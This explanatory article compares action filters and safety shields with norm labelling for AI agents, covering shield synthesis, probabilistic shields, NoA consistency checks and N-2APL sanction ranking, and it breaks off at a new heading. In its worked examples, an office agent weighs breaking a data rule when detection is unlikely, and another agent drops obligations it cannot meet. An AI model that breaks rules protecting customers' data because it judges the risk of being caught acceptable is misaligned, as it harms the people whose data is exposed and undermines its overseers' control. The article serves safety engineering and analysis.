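# Action filters and norm-aware decision-making in AI agents

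## What is the difference between removing a prohibited action and labelling it?

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions, often many in a row without a person approving each one. Some agents steer robots or vehicles, while others send email, move files and place orders on somebody's behalf. Almost all of them work under rules about what they must not do, and designers can implement such a rule in two ways. They can remove the prohibited action with an action filter, which is any mechanism that stops the agent from choosing or carrying out the action, whatever the agent prefers. Or they can leave the action available and label it with the rules it would fulfil or break, so that the agent can consider them when deciding what to do.

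Much of the time, an agent behaves the same whether a prohibited action is removed or labelled, because it has no reason to take that action. Its behaviour differs between the two designs when the rule conflicts with the task. Research on such conflicts comes from reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and reward; normative multi-agent systems, which are groups of software agents under common rules; and deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission.

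### The loop in which an agent acts

An agent observes the state of its environment and chooses from the set of actions available in that state. The action changes the environment, and the agent observes the new state and chooses again. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the state might be its position and battery charge, and the actions might be the directions in which it can move.

Reinforcement learning's standard notation for this loop is the Markov decision process, which Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) write as (S, A, T, r, γ) in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. S is the set of states and A the set of actions. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward r(s, a) is the number the agent receives for taking a in s, and γ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The agent chooses actions using its policy, π(a|s),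 a function that gives its action, or the probability of each action, in every state. "Policy" here means this function, not a rule such as a company policy.

Nothing in that list marks an action as wrong. The notation can only give an action a low reward or leave it out of A, so a designer who wants to prohibit an action has to add the prohibition somewhere. The designer can filter the action by removing it from A, overruling π when it chooses the action, or changing T so that the action has no effect. Lowering r for the action penalizes it. A label adds information to the loop about a rule that the five original items do not contain.

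### Norms, and what it means to break one

*Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines a norm as a rule that prescribes what is obligatory, permissible or prohibited in a given situation. An agent obeys a norm when it acts as the norm prescribes and violates it when it acts to the contrary. An obligation requires the agent to do something or bring something about, while a prohibition requires it to refrain. A permission leaves the agent free to act, either because no rule forbids the action or because a rule expressly allows it.

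Programmers need more than this. Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, present a language in which an obligation has four parts: the agent it binds, a condition that must hold for it to stay in force, the state of affairs that the agent must bring about, and a deadline. If the state of affairs comes about in time, the obligation ends as fulfilled. If the deadline comes first, it ends as unfulfilled. In their toy example an agent called alice has three seconds to reach a certain state, and failure triggers a fine, unless alice is in an emergency. The fine is a sanction, a cost that falls on an agent because it broke a norm. (Yan and colleagues also count rewards for compliance as sanctions, a wider use than the everyday one.)

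The fine and the exception for emergencies are needed only because alice can leave an obligation unfulfilled.

### Jones and Sergot's distinction

The philosopher Andrew Jones and the computer scientist Marek Sergot stressed this point in the early 1990s. In *On the Rôle of Deontic Logic in the Characterization of Normative Systems* (Jones and Sergot, 1995), they used the library regulations at Imperial College to argue that a description of a normative system needs deontic logic whenever it must distinguish what ought to be the case from what is the case. A library has to make this distinction every day, because some books that ought to have been returned have not been.

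Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, in *Regulated MAS*, credit the same two authors with the distinction between regimentation and regulation, which is now central to the field. Regimentation makes it impossible for agents to violate a rule, while regulation leaves them able to violate it but leads them to choose not to. Noriega and colleagues remark that a rule nobody can break looks more like a physical law, such as the conservation of energy, than a norm. Their banking example shows that designers cannot always choose between the two approaches. A bank's software can prevent an account from going below zero, because the balance exists only inside the software, but it cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more money than the account holds. Similarly, Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, give the duty to return a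 library book within two weeks as an example of a norm that no system can regiment.

Bench-Capon's *Analysing Norms with Transition Systems* illustrates three ways to regulate behaviour with an example from Ullmann-Margalit's work on norms. Two machine gunners must hold off an enemy until reinforcements come, but each does better by running away, whatever the other does. The army can chain them to their guns, which is regimentation because it makes desertion impossible. It can shoot deserters, which is enforcement because the system lets the violation happen and then responds, changing the consequences of desertion. Or it can train the gunners to be so loyal to their comrades and regiment that they would rather stay, which changes what they want without changing their available actions or the consequences.

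### Three places for a filter, and one for a label

A filter can remove prohibited actions before the agent chooses, so the agent picks only from those that remain. Bench-Capon illustrates this with a menu in which the forbidden items are greyed out, and Krasowski and colleagues call this technique action masking.

A filter can also act after the agent has chosen from the full set of actions but before the chosen action is executed. If the action fails the filter's check, the system can substitute a safe one, and Krasowski and colleagues distinguish two ways of doing this. Action replacement uses an action that the system has verified as safe, either picked at random or supplied by a fallback controller. Action projection uses the safe action closest to the one the agent chose. If an agent chooses to swing a robot arm too fast, replacement might stop the arm, while projection would let it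 swing at the highest safe speed. Projection needs a measure of distance between actions, and Krasowski and colleagues note that discrete actions may not have one. For example, there is no obvious distance between sending an email and deleting a file. A system with discrete actions can still refuse the action and return an error. A shield, which is a filter that engineers compute from a formal safety rule and a model of the environment, can act either before or after the agent chooses.

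The environment itself can filter actions. *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics*, by Dastani, Grossi and colleagues, presents a program for a simulated train station in which passengers ought to have tickets. When an agent attempts an action, the system works out the resulting state and applies its rules to that state. Standing on the platform without a ticket is an ordinary violation, so the system allows the action and fines the agent ten euros. Sitting in the train without a ticket is a specially designated violation, and the system does not execute any action that would produce it. The program thus regiments the norm for the train and enforces the norm for the platform, without assuming that agents can reason about norms. However, the system must observe every action and determine its effects, which is easy in a simulation but hard in most other settings.

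Checking results instead of filtering actions has an advantage when nobody can tell in advance which action will break the rule. Grossi and colleagues imagine a norm against throwing a six with a die. A filter on actions would have to prohibit throwing the die, but an environment that can reverse results may let the agent throw, then undo the throw if a six comes up.

What the agent observes depends on where the prohibited action is blocked. Masking removes the action before the agent chooses, so the agent sees no trace of it. If a filter blocks the action after the agent has chosen it, the agent may observe that something else happened, or that nothing did.

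Labelling, like masking, happens after the agent observes the state and before it chooses an action, but it leaves every action available. The agent architecture NoA has used both methods. According to Yan and colleagues, its original version excluded actions that violated the agent's norms, and an extension labels them instead. *Informed Deliberation during Norm-Governed Practical Reasoning* describes these labels, which cross-reference actions and norms and leave the agent free to follow or violate the norms.

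### Three routes for one report

Suppose an office agent has to send a report containing customer data to an outside auditor by five o'clock. It could use the auditor's upload portal, the company's encrypted mail gateway, or a public link from a file-sharing service, but a company rule prohibits public links for documents with customer data. A filter removes the public link before the agent chooses, leaving the portal and the mail gateway. With labelling, the agent still has all three options, and the public link carries a note that using it would break the rule. On an ordinary day, an agent with either system uses the portal, so their behaviour looks the same.

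At half past four the portal goes down, and the mail gateway rejects the report as too large. The filtered agent has no other way to send it, so it can only wait, try again, or report that it has failed. If it reports failure, it will mention the portal and the gateway but not the link, which was never among its options. If the filter had instead acted after the agent chose but before it executed the action, the agent could have tried the link and reported the refusal, which would at least tell a manager that a rule applied.

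The labelled agent can hold the report back, or send it by the public link and accept the consequences. Its choice depends on how much weight it gives the rule. Suppose on-time delivery is worth 10, delivery the next morning is worth 4, and the sanction for breaking the rule is 20. If the company always notices a breach, sending by the link is worth 10 − 20 = −10, so the agent waits. If the company notices only one breach in four, the expected sanction is 5 and sending by the link is worth 10 − 5 = 5, so the agent sends. Bench-Capon points out that an authority must raise its sanctions where detection is uncertain. In this case, the sanction would have to exceed 24 before waiting became the better choice again. The filtered agent makes no such calculation, because the filter has removed the link from its options.

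An agent can also give weight to a norm itself, without the threat of a fine. Bench-Capon models this by adding compliance to the values that an action promotes or demotes, alongside values such as safety and progress. An agent that ranks compliance above punctuality will hold the report back even if nobody is watching. It then acts as the filtered agent does, but it can still name the option it rejected.

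That gives the agent a third option, which is to ask. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) propose something similar for machines that refuse an order. The machine must give its reasons, and in some cases a person may then override the refusal. If the reason is that the order is illegal or unethical, the paper would allow an override provided that the person understands that a violation will occur and assumes liability for it. So the office agent could tell its manager in writing that the portal and the gateway have failed, that a public link would work, and that the rule on customer data prohibits it. It is less clear than the proposal suggests whether the manager should be able to approve the link. The paper allows no override when the danger falls on bystanders, partly because they cannot consent to the risk, and the customers whose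 data would go over the public link have not consented either.

Neither design helps much when there is a way to break the rule that nobody anticipated. If the agent can also paste the report's text into a public online document, a filter that lists only the public link will allow it, and a labelling system will not label it. An agent that is given the wording of the rule along with the labels might infer that the rule covers this case too, but that depends on how well it reasons.

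An agent can still take an action that has only been labelled as prohibited, and the dispute is about whether that freedom justifies the risk. Krasowski and colleagues argue that only a filter's hard guarantee is enough where a failure would be disastrous, in training as much as in use. An agent that weighs a rule may weigh it wrongly. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues support labelling because people can write constraints that fit every situation exactly only in small, controlled environments. Elsewhere, an agent will sometimes have to disobey a rule to act responsibly. Grossi and colleagues point out that both agents and rule-makers are limited reasoners. Rule-makers often favour regimentation because agents make mistakes, but they also write norms for circumstances they cannot foresee. For that reason, Grossi and colleagues say, most people prefer enforcement, at least when the legal system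 is reliable.

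## How does a filter remove prohibited actions, and what can it guarantee?

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden actions. One line of code could remove the public link from the office agent's options, without any information about what the link does. A list is not enough when an action breaks no rule itself but leads to a state in which the agent can no longer avoid breaking one. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, give the example of a car heading for a cliff. The car has to brake long before the edge, while driving on still does no harm. A filter that checked only the next moment would let the car continue until it was too late to stop.

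Alshiekh and colleagues (2017) therefore compute a shield in advance. Bloem and others had already attached shields to conventional control systems. The 2017 paper applied the idea to reinforcement learning, where the need is greater because a learning agent finds out what its actions do by trying them. The shield works from the first step of training.

### From a rule to a shield

The designer first writes the rule in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, with operators such as G for "always" and X for "at the next step". The rule has to be a safety rule, which means that every violation happens at a definite point and later events cannot repair it. Examples are "the tank never runs dry" and "once the valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". A standard algorithm then turns the formula into an automaton, a set of states with transitions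 between them that records as much of the past as the rule requires. For the valve rule, it has to record how long ago the valve last moved.

The designer also supplies a model of the environment, called an abstraction. It specifies only which observations can follow which actions, leaving out probabilities and anything irrelevant to the rule. The abstraction can be crude, but it must be conservative, meaning that it allows for anything the real environment can do.

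A program then combines the automaton and the abstraction into a game between the environment and the system. In each round, the environment picks an observation the abstraction allows, and the system responds with an action. The system loses if the game ever reaches a state that breaks the rule. Real environments are seldom hostile, but a system that can win against the worst possible behaviour is also safe against any other.

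*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), describes how the program solves the game backwards. The program starts with a list of the states that break the rule. It then adds every state from which the environment can force the agent into a state already on the list, and repeats this until no more states qualify. The remaining states form the winning region. From any of them, the agent has at least one action that is certain to keep it in the region. The shield allows every such action and blocks the rest.

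Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield is correct, because an agent that never leaves the winning region never breaks the rule and never runs out of allowed actions. They also prove that it interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits both the abstraction and everything observed so far, the action would leave a chance of a violation that no later behaviour could remove. A shield that allowed such an action would not be safe.

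### The water tank

The running example is a hot-water tank with a valve that a learning agent opens and closes. The agent's task is to save energy, but nobody knows in advance how the heater's consumption depends on the water level, so the agent has to learn this. The tank holds 100 litres. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second while the valve is open and stops while it is closed. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre a second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each change the valve must keep its new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

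In temporal logic, the limits on the water level are G(level > 0) and G(level < 100). The rule for closing the valve is

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)),

which means that if the valve is open now and closed a second later, it must stay closed for the two seconds after that. A matching formula covers opening. Combining the rule with the abstraction gives a game with 602 states, most of which are winning. The shield that comes out of it prevents the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. When the level falls too low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the tank holds at least 4 litres.

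Both numbers follow from the worst case. Opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds of inflow, possibly at 2 litres a second with no outflow. From 93 litres the level could rise to 99, which is just inside the limit, but from 94 it could reach 100. Solving backwards shows that 98 litres is a losing position if the valve has to stay open for one more second, so 96 is a losing position with two seconds to go. The shield therefore cannot allow the valve to open at 94. Closing the valve commits the agent to three seconds without inflow, during which 3 litres could drain away, leaving 1 litre if the tank held 4 and nothing if it held 3.

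Opening the valve at 94 litres would usually do no harm. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) use a version of the tank in which the inflow is either 1 or 2 litres a second, the outflow is either 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally likely. The tank would then fill up only if the inflow were 2 and the outflow 0 for three seconds in a row, which has a probability of (1/4)³, or 1 in 64. The shield still blocks the action because its model contains no probabilities.

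Between those limits, the agent can look for the cheapest water level, as long as it follows the three-second rule. The computation took less than a second. It can be this quick because the time it takes depends on the rule and the abstraction, not on everything the agent observes. In another of the paper's experiments, an agent learned the submarine game *Seaquest* from screen images, while its shield used only the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers it had picked up.

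### Before the learner or after it

Suppose the tank holds 95 litres and the valve is closed. Alshiekh and colleagues call a shield placed before the learner preemptive. It offers the learner only "close". A post-posed shield, placed after the learner, sends "close" to the valve even if the learner chose "open". More recent papers call these designs pre-shields and post-shields.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that pre-shields and post-shields can be converted into each other. For example, a pre-shield's list can be made from all the choices that the post-shield would leave unchanged. The shield's placement therefore does not affect safety, but it does affect how easily engineers can add the shield and how well the agent learns.

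A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of allowed actions, and several widely used algorithms have versions that do. A post-shield works with any algorithm, even with a trained agent whose policy is fixed, and the agent needs no information about the shield.

The disadvantage of a post-shield is that it must select the substitute action. In Alshiekh and colleagues' basic construction, it selects an arbitrary safe action, which may have little to do with the agent's goal. They suggest having the agent rank its actions, so that the shield can use the highest-ranked safe one and select its own substitute only when every ranked action is unsafe.

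Substitution also makes it unclear which action earned the reward. If the agent chose "open" but the shield kept the valve closed and the energy bill fell, an ordinary learning algorithm would credit the saving to "open". In their review, Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the action that the shield carried out. Alshiekh and colleagues consider also assigning the rejected action either a penalty or the reward that the substitute earned. Neither option ensures that the agent stops choosing the rejected action, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

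### The masking formula

For an agent that chooses at random according to a policy, masking is a short calculation. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, define a shield as a function, written here as safe(s, a), that equals 1 if action a is safe in state s and 0 if it is not. As long as at least one action is safe, the shielded policy is

π_shielded(a|s) = π(a|s) × safe(s, a) / Z,

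where Z is the sum of π(a′|s) × safe(s, a′) over all actions a′. Multiplying by safe(s, a) sets the probability of every unsafe action to zero, and dividing by Z makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1 again. If no action is safe, a default policy takes over.

Suppose the office agent's policy favours the public link because it is the quickest route, and assigns probabilities of 0.7 to the link, 0.2 to the upload portal and 0.1 to the mail gateway. The filter blocks the link by setting its probability to 0. The remaining probabilities add up to Z = 0.3, and dividing each by Z gives about 0.67 for the portal and 0.33 for the gateway. The portal is still twice as likely as the gateway, so the mask has removed the link without changing how the agent ranks the other routes.

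The formula fails if the policy gives the link a probability of exactly 1, because Z is then 0 even though two safe routes remain. Heck and colleagues handle this case by choosing among the safe actions with equal probability.

The default policy might be to hold the report and alert a manager. A shield computed from a winning region never needs a default policy if the agent starts inside the region, because every state there has a safe action. Where states and actions are continuous, as in robot navigation, designers have to establish separately that the shield can produce a safe action in every state, a property called *realizability*. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a way to verify this property, even for rules that depend on the past, such as a ban on going round in circles. In some situations no action complies with the rule, and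 then no filter can enforce it.

### Shields that allow some risk

The tank's shield blocks an action that would cause an overflow 1 time in 64, and would still block it if the chance were 1 in a million. In many environments, a shield this strict would block almost every action. A delivery drone, for instance, can never rule out a collision with another aircraft that flies erratically. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) therefore put the probabilities back into the model and blocked an action only if it was too risky compared with the safest action available.

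Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, state the test precisely. The risk of an action is the probability of breaking the rule within a set number of steps if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield allows an action if

δ × (risk of the action) ≤ (risk of the safest action),

where δ is a threshold between 0 and 1. If δ is 1, only the safest action passes. If δ is 0.5, an action can be up to twice as risky as the safest one. The safest action always passes, so the agent always has something to do.

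A relative threshold adapts to the situation, but not always sensibly. With δ at 0.5, if the safest action has a risk of 0.3, the shield allows actions with a risk of up to 0.6. If the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks every action with any risk, which makes it as strict as the tank's shield. For example, a robot that could always avoid a collision by standing still might never be allowed to move.

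Engineers can instead set a fixed limit on risk and fall back on the safest action when nothing meets it. In that case, *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows every action whose safety is within a set margin of the best available. A fixed limit can also be too strict. Könighofer and colleagues trained agents to play a two-player version of the computer game *Snake*, in which a snake wins by eating all its apples before its rival does and loses if it crashes. Agents with a risk limit of 0.01 earned slightly less reward in training than an agent with a limit of 0.5, because the strict shield kept them away from apples whenever there was a slight risk of collision, which gave the rival time to finish first.

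Neither kind of threshold limits an agent's total risk. The review by Könighofer and colleagues gives a four-step example in which the overall probability of disaster must not exceed 0.1. At each step, action A is safe and action B leads to disaster with a probability of 0.1, so the agent can choose B only once. But a shield that uses only the current state will allow B every time, because the agent could still choose A from then on. If the agent chooses B at all four steps, the probability of disaster is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34.

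A shield can avoid this by keeping a record of the risk already taken, but Heck and colleagues prove that it must then block actions by some safe agents. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms, each with a safe action and a fatal one, and the overall probability of death must not exceed 0.5. An agent that would choose the fatal action in only one room meets the limit, but one that would choose it in both is certain to die. The shield observes only the room the agent enters, so it cannot distinguish these agents. To keep every agent within the limit, it must block the fatal action in at least one room, which also restricts an agent that would choose it only there and already met the limit.

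The best safe shield allows as many policies as possible without exceeding the limit. Heck and colleagues build such shields step by step from records of agents' past behavior. In their experiments, these shields kept the guarantee and were much more permissive than the alternatives, but they could need many records. A simpler design, which assumes the worst about everything the shield cannot see, was also safe but allowed only the same actions as a classical shield.

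### Computing the shield while the agent acts

Calculating the risk of every action in every state takes a long time. For a game similar to *Snake*, an earlier team needed about six hours to compute a shield that covered the next ten steps. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) proposed doing the calculation while the agent acts, and only for states it might soon reach. The method suits agents that do not have to decide at every step. While a snake moves along a corridor, the program has time to calculate the risk of each exit from the next crossing, taking into account all the moves the rival might make before the snake arrives.

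In a 2022 paper, the same group timed 200 calculations for each setting. Looking up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second. Looking 20 steps ahead took less than a second on average and about three seconds at worst. The time grows exponentially with the number of steps and has no guaranteed upper limit, so Könighofer and colleagues restrict the method to agents that can wait for the calculation to finish. It therefore suits a warehouse robot that can stop at the end of a corridor, but not a car on a motorway.

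A limited horizon also leaves out later dangers, so the agent may reach a state in which every action is risky. With an unlimited horizon, even an unlikely accident becomes almost certain, so nearly every action appears unsafe. The 2022 paper recommends a horizon longer than the distance between any two neighbouring decision points.

### A toolkit for grid worlds

In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) argue that few engineers use shields because the software does not fit their usual tools and because writing a formal model takes expertise. Their Python library, TempestPy, connects a program that computes shields to Gymnasium, a standard interface for reinforcement learning. They also extended MiniGrid, a popular collection of small grid worlds, with slippery tiles and other moving agents. The extension, MiniGridSafe, automatically generates a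 formal model of each world.

TempestPy calculates the risk of an action by taking each state that could follow, multiplying its probability by the lowest risk the agent could achieve from there, and adding up the results. Suppose a step is harmless except for a 0.1 chance of sliding the agent to a tile where even the safest move has a 0.1 chance of ending in lava. The step's risk is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. A shield with a fixed limit of 0.01 allows the step, while one with a limit of 0.001 blocks it and so keeps the agent further from the lava.

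Pranger and Könighofer used these two limits in a world where the agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava, with a 0.1 chance of slipping. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the lava. Averaged over five runs, the agents with either shield earned high rewards early in training and had few accidents. An agent without a shield eventually earned a reasonable reward too, but it kept falling into the lava throughout training. A shield that works correctly can still allow some accidents because both limits are above zero.

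In another world, the agent had to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling opponent. The limit was zero, and the shield accounted for anything the opponent might do, although the opponent actually followed a fixed route. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided capture. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent well, and its reward stayed low.

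MiniGridSafe generates the shield's model from the environment itself, so these experiments show what a shield can do when its model is right. For a real robot, engineers would have to write the model and a function that translates the robot's observations into the model's states. The toolkit also has to list every state individually, which limits it to small environments. According to the 2025 review, the most advanced methods can handle billions of states, but real applications may need far more.

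### What the guarantee depends on

A shield's proof applies to a model of the world, so it holds in the real world only if the model, the rule and the sensing are all correct.

The model has to include everything the environment can do that affects the rule. If a pressure surge pushed the tank's inflow to 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could add 9 litres and overflow the tank, even though the shield had worked as designed. The proof covers only environments that fit the abstraction, so the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues treats any departure from the abstraction as a win for the system. After such a departure is detected, no action counts as losing and the shield stops blocking anything. The designer could allow for surges by assuming an inflow of up to 3 litres a second, but the agent could then open the valve only at 90 litres or below. More cautious models make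 shields more restrictive, and Könighofer and colleagues observed in 2020 that the coarse abstractions engineers use for complex environments can keep an agent from exploring properly and finding its best policy.

When engineers cannot write a model, they can learn one from data, but the guarantee is weaker. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses ranges of probabilities instead of exact values, and its guarantee holds only with high probability. Waga and colleagues build an approximate model while the agent trains and allow actions it has not yet tried, because otherwise it could not explore. Their shield significantly reduced accidents in training but did not rule them out. Shperberg and colleagues use no model and instead record each catastrophic action in a table, so that no agent with access to the table repeats it. An agent still has to make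 each mistake once, and it can be hard to tell which action was the mistake, since the one that made an accident unavoidable may have come many steps earlier.

The rule has to express what the designer wants. If the tank's designer forgot the three-second requirement, the same algorithm would produce a shield that let the agent open and close the valve every second until it wore out, and both proofs would still hold. The shield would also let the agent fill the tank with cold water faster than the heater could warm it, because the rule does not cover temperature.

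Finally, the shield has to receive the correct state. If the tank's gauge reads 2 litres too low, the shield will allow the valve to open when the tank really holds 95 litres, and the level could reach 101. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) addresses noisy sensors by giving each action a probability of being safe instead of classing it strictly as safe or unsafe. That helps if the designer knows roughly how unreliable the sensors are. The office agent's filter has the same weakness, because it relies on a program to recognise which documents contain customer data. If that program overlooks a hidden column in a spreadsheet, the filter will leave the public link among the agent's options.

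## How does an agent reason with actions that are labelled as prohibited?

An agent needs to know which norm each labelled action would break, and whether another action would achieve the same result without breaking any, to choose well among them. The labelling version of NoA, Martin Kollingbaum and Timothy Norman's architecture, derives this information from a description of what each plan does.

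The labels give an agent enough information to choose a plan when at least one plan complies with every norm. When none does, the agent also needs a way to compare a norm with a goal, or one norm with another. NoA largely leaves that comparison to negotiation between people or agents, while other designs use a ranking or numerical values.

### Plans that declare their effects

NoA builds on belief-desire-intention (BDI), a common design for software agents. A BDI agent has beliefs about the world, goals it would like to achieve, and plans it has committed to, which it usually takes from a library that a programmer wrote in advance. In *Norm Refinement*, Kollingbaum, Norman and colleagues require every plan in the library to declare its effects, which are the states of affairs the plan will bring about or end. A norm can then apply to a plan by naming either the plan or one of its effects.

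A plan p is consistent with the agent's norms if

p ∉ T_F, and S_F ∩ effects(p) = ∅, and S_O ∩ neg_effects(p) = ∅.

Here T_F is the set of currently prohibited actions, S_F is the set of prohibited states, and S_O is the set of states the agent is obliged to bring about. A plan is consistent if it is not prohibited, none of its effects is prohibited, and it does not undo anything the agent is obliged to achieve. Suppose a plan frees disk space by deleting old files. No norm prohibits the plan or the free space, but the plan is still inconsistent if one of the files is a report the agent is still obliged to deliver.

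Checking effects catches some breaches that a list of prohibited actions misses, such as the office agent pasting its report into a public document. If "customer data is public" is a declared effect of both that plan and the public link, a single prohibition on that state labels both. But the check relies on declared effects, so a plan that publishes the data will be labelled consistent if its programmer forgot to declare that effect.

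An obligation usually leaves open how the agent is to fulfil it, so NoA checks every plan that would do so. Kollingbaum and colleagues call the obligation strongly consistent if none of these plans breaks another norm, which lets the agent pick any of them. The obligation is weakly consistent if at least one plan breaks no other norm, so the agent can comply if it picks carefully. It is inconsistent if every plan breaks another norm.

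The office agent's duty to send its report was weakly consistent while the portal and the mail gateway worked, and became inconsistent once only the public link was left.

### The research contract

Kollingbaum and colleagues illustrate the levels with a research institute that has signed a contract with a company. The contract obliges the institute to deliver an analysis of the company's data, prohibits it from disclosing the data, and leaves no money for extra costs. The institute's agent needs a computing service to run the analysis, and two are available. A non-profit organisation's service is free but requires users to make their data public. A commercial provider doesn't require this, but its fee exceeds the budget.

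To use either service, the institute has to accept a further contract with the provider. The non-profit's contract obliges it to disclose the data, and the commercial provider's obliges it to pay. The institute's contract with the company rules out both.

The agent is obliged to bring about the state "analysis delivered" and prohibited from bringing about "data public" or "budget exceeded". A plan is inconsistent if its effects include a prohibited state. The plan to use the free service would deliver the analysis but make the data public, and the plan to use the commercial service would exceed the budget, so both are inconsistent. No other plan would produce the analysis, so the obligation to deliver it is also inconsistent.

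A filter would have removed both services. With labels, the agent can report that either service could do the analysis, but that the contract with the company prohibits one for confidentiality reasons and the other for budget reasons. The institute then knows whom to approach and what to ask for.

The free service becomes a consistent option if the company lifts the confidentiality clause, and the commercial service becomes one if the company raises the budget. Either concession alone moves the obligation from inconsistent to weakly consistent, which is all the institute needs. Strong consistency would require both. In Kollingbaum and colleagues' solution, the institute asks for more money. The free service then keeps its label, and the agent can avoid it.

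### Changing a norm by the right amount

Most norms cover a range of actions, which Kollingbaum and colleagues call the norm's scope. They use a toy world of blocks to show how far a norm has to change before an agent can comply. Suppose an agent can move block a or b from position r or s to position u or v, which makes eight possible moves. One norm prohibits it from moving block a, which covers four of the eight. Another obliges it to move block a from r, which it could do by moving the block to u or v. The prohibition covers both moves, so the obligation is inconsistent.

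Several changes to the norms would make the obligation at least weakly consistent. If the prohibition is narrowed to moving a from s, neither move is prohibited and the obligation is strongly consistent. If the obligation is widened so that moving any block fulfils it, the agent has eight ways to fulfil it. Four of these are still prohibited, so the obligation is weakly consistent. A permission can also override the prohibition for particular moves. The obligation is then weakly consistent if the permission covers only the move from r to u, and strongly consistent if it covers every move of a from r.

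All of these have counterparts in the research contract. A higher spending limit narrows the prohibition on overspending. A permission to buy this service has the same effect on the analysis but leaves the limit in force for everything else, which the company may prefer. The non-profit could widen the obligation in its own contract, for instance by letting the institute publish a different data set instead of the company's.

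Kollingbaum and colleagues argue that nobody can ensure that norms never conflict, even in simple scenarios, because agents take on new contracts while they are still bound by old ones. The company and the non-profit each wrote reasonable terms, and neither had reason to consult the other. NoA therefore lets conflicts arise and helps the agent deal with them.

But if the company refuses both requests, the agent must leak the data, overspend or deliver nothing. Although its labels show which norms each plan breaks, the consistency levels only classify a plan as consistent or not, so they don't distinguish publishing a client's data from going slightly over budget.

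### Ranking goals against sanctions

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2012), in *Programming Norm-Aware Agents*, settle such cases by rank. They present N-2APL, a programming language for BDI agents in which norms have sanctions and obligations also have deadlines. An organisation monitors the agents and sends each one a message when a norm starts to apply to it. An obligation arrives in the form

obligation(agent, state, deadline, sanction),

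and in the paper's example the agent is a reviewer for a scientific conference. When the conference assigns a paper, the reviewer is obliged to return a review before the conference notifies authors of its decisions. A reviewer who fails to do so goes on a blacklist. A prohibition arrives without a deadline, and its sanction applies every time the agent breaks it.

The agent adds each obligation to its list of goals and gives it the same rank as the sanction for violating it. Alechina and colleagues state that the agent pursues an obligation only to avoid the sanction. A norm with a trivial sanction therefore has little influence on the agent, however much it matters to the organisation.

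The programmer ranks goals and sanctions together in a single order. A late review for a major conference might damage a reviewer's reputation more than a late review for an informal workshop, so the sanction for it ranks higher, and a family emergency ranks above both. Alechina and colleagues call an agent "social" if it puts every obligation above its own goals, and "selfish" if it does the reverse. A social agent fulfils all its obligations if it has plans that can meet all the deadlines together, while a selfish agent may, in the worst case, incur every sanction in the system.

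Each plan has an estimated duration. Some plans, such as reviewing a paper, need the agent's full attention, so it can carry out only one of these at a time. Others can run in parallel. For example, a reviewer can eat a sandwich on the train while reading.

To build its schedule, the agent goes through its plans from the highest rank to the lowest. It drops any plan that cannot finish on time or that would break a prohibition whose sanction ranks above the plan's goal. If a plan needs undivided attention, the agent inserts it in deadline order among the other such plans, and keeps it only if all of them would still finish on time.

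Suppose it is nine in the morning. The family emergency will take three hours and cannot wait beyond noon. The conference review takes four hours and is due at five, and the workshop review takes three hours and is due at three. The agent first schedules the emergency, from nine to twelve, and then the conference review, from twelve to four. When it tries to add the workshop review, the earlier deadline puts that review ahead of the conference review. The workshop review would run from twelve to three and the conference review from three to seven, two hours late. The agent therefore drops the workshop review and accepts the sanction.

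If the workshop review had taken only one hour, the agent would have had time for both reviews and would have written the less important one first. This is because the agent selects plans for its schedule by rank but orders them by deadline.

The agent repeats this whenever it considers a new plan, so an emergency that comes up at eleven can displace a review it has already begun. It also drops any obligation it can no longer fulfil in time, because the sanction will then apply anyway and N-2APL gives the agent no other reason to finish. A conference that prefers a review an hour late to no review would have to express this in its norms, for example with a smaller sanction for lateness and a second obligation with a later deadline.

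In the research contract, suppose the worst outcome is being sued for disclosing the data, followed by losing the contract for failing to deliver, and then a reprimand for overspending. Using the free service would break a prohibition that ranks above the goal of delivering the analysis, so the agent drops that plan. Using the commercial service would break only a prohibition that ranks below that goal, so the agent buys the service, delivers the analysis and accepts the reprimand. If the reprimand ranked above losing the contract, the agent would drop both plans and miss the deadline.

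### Why N-2APL ranks instead of adding up

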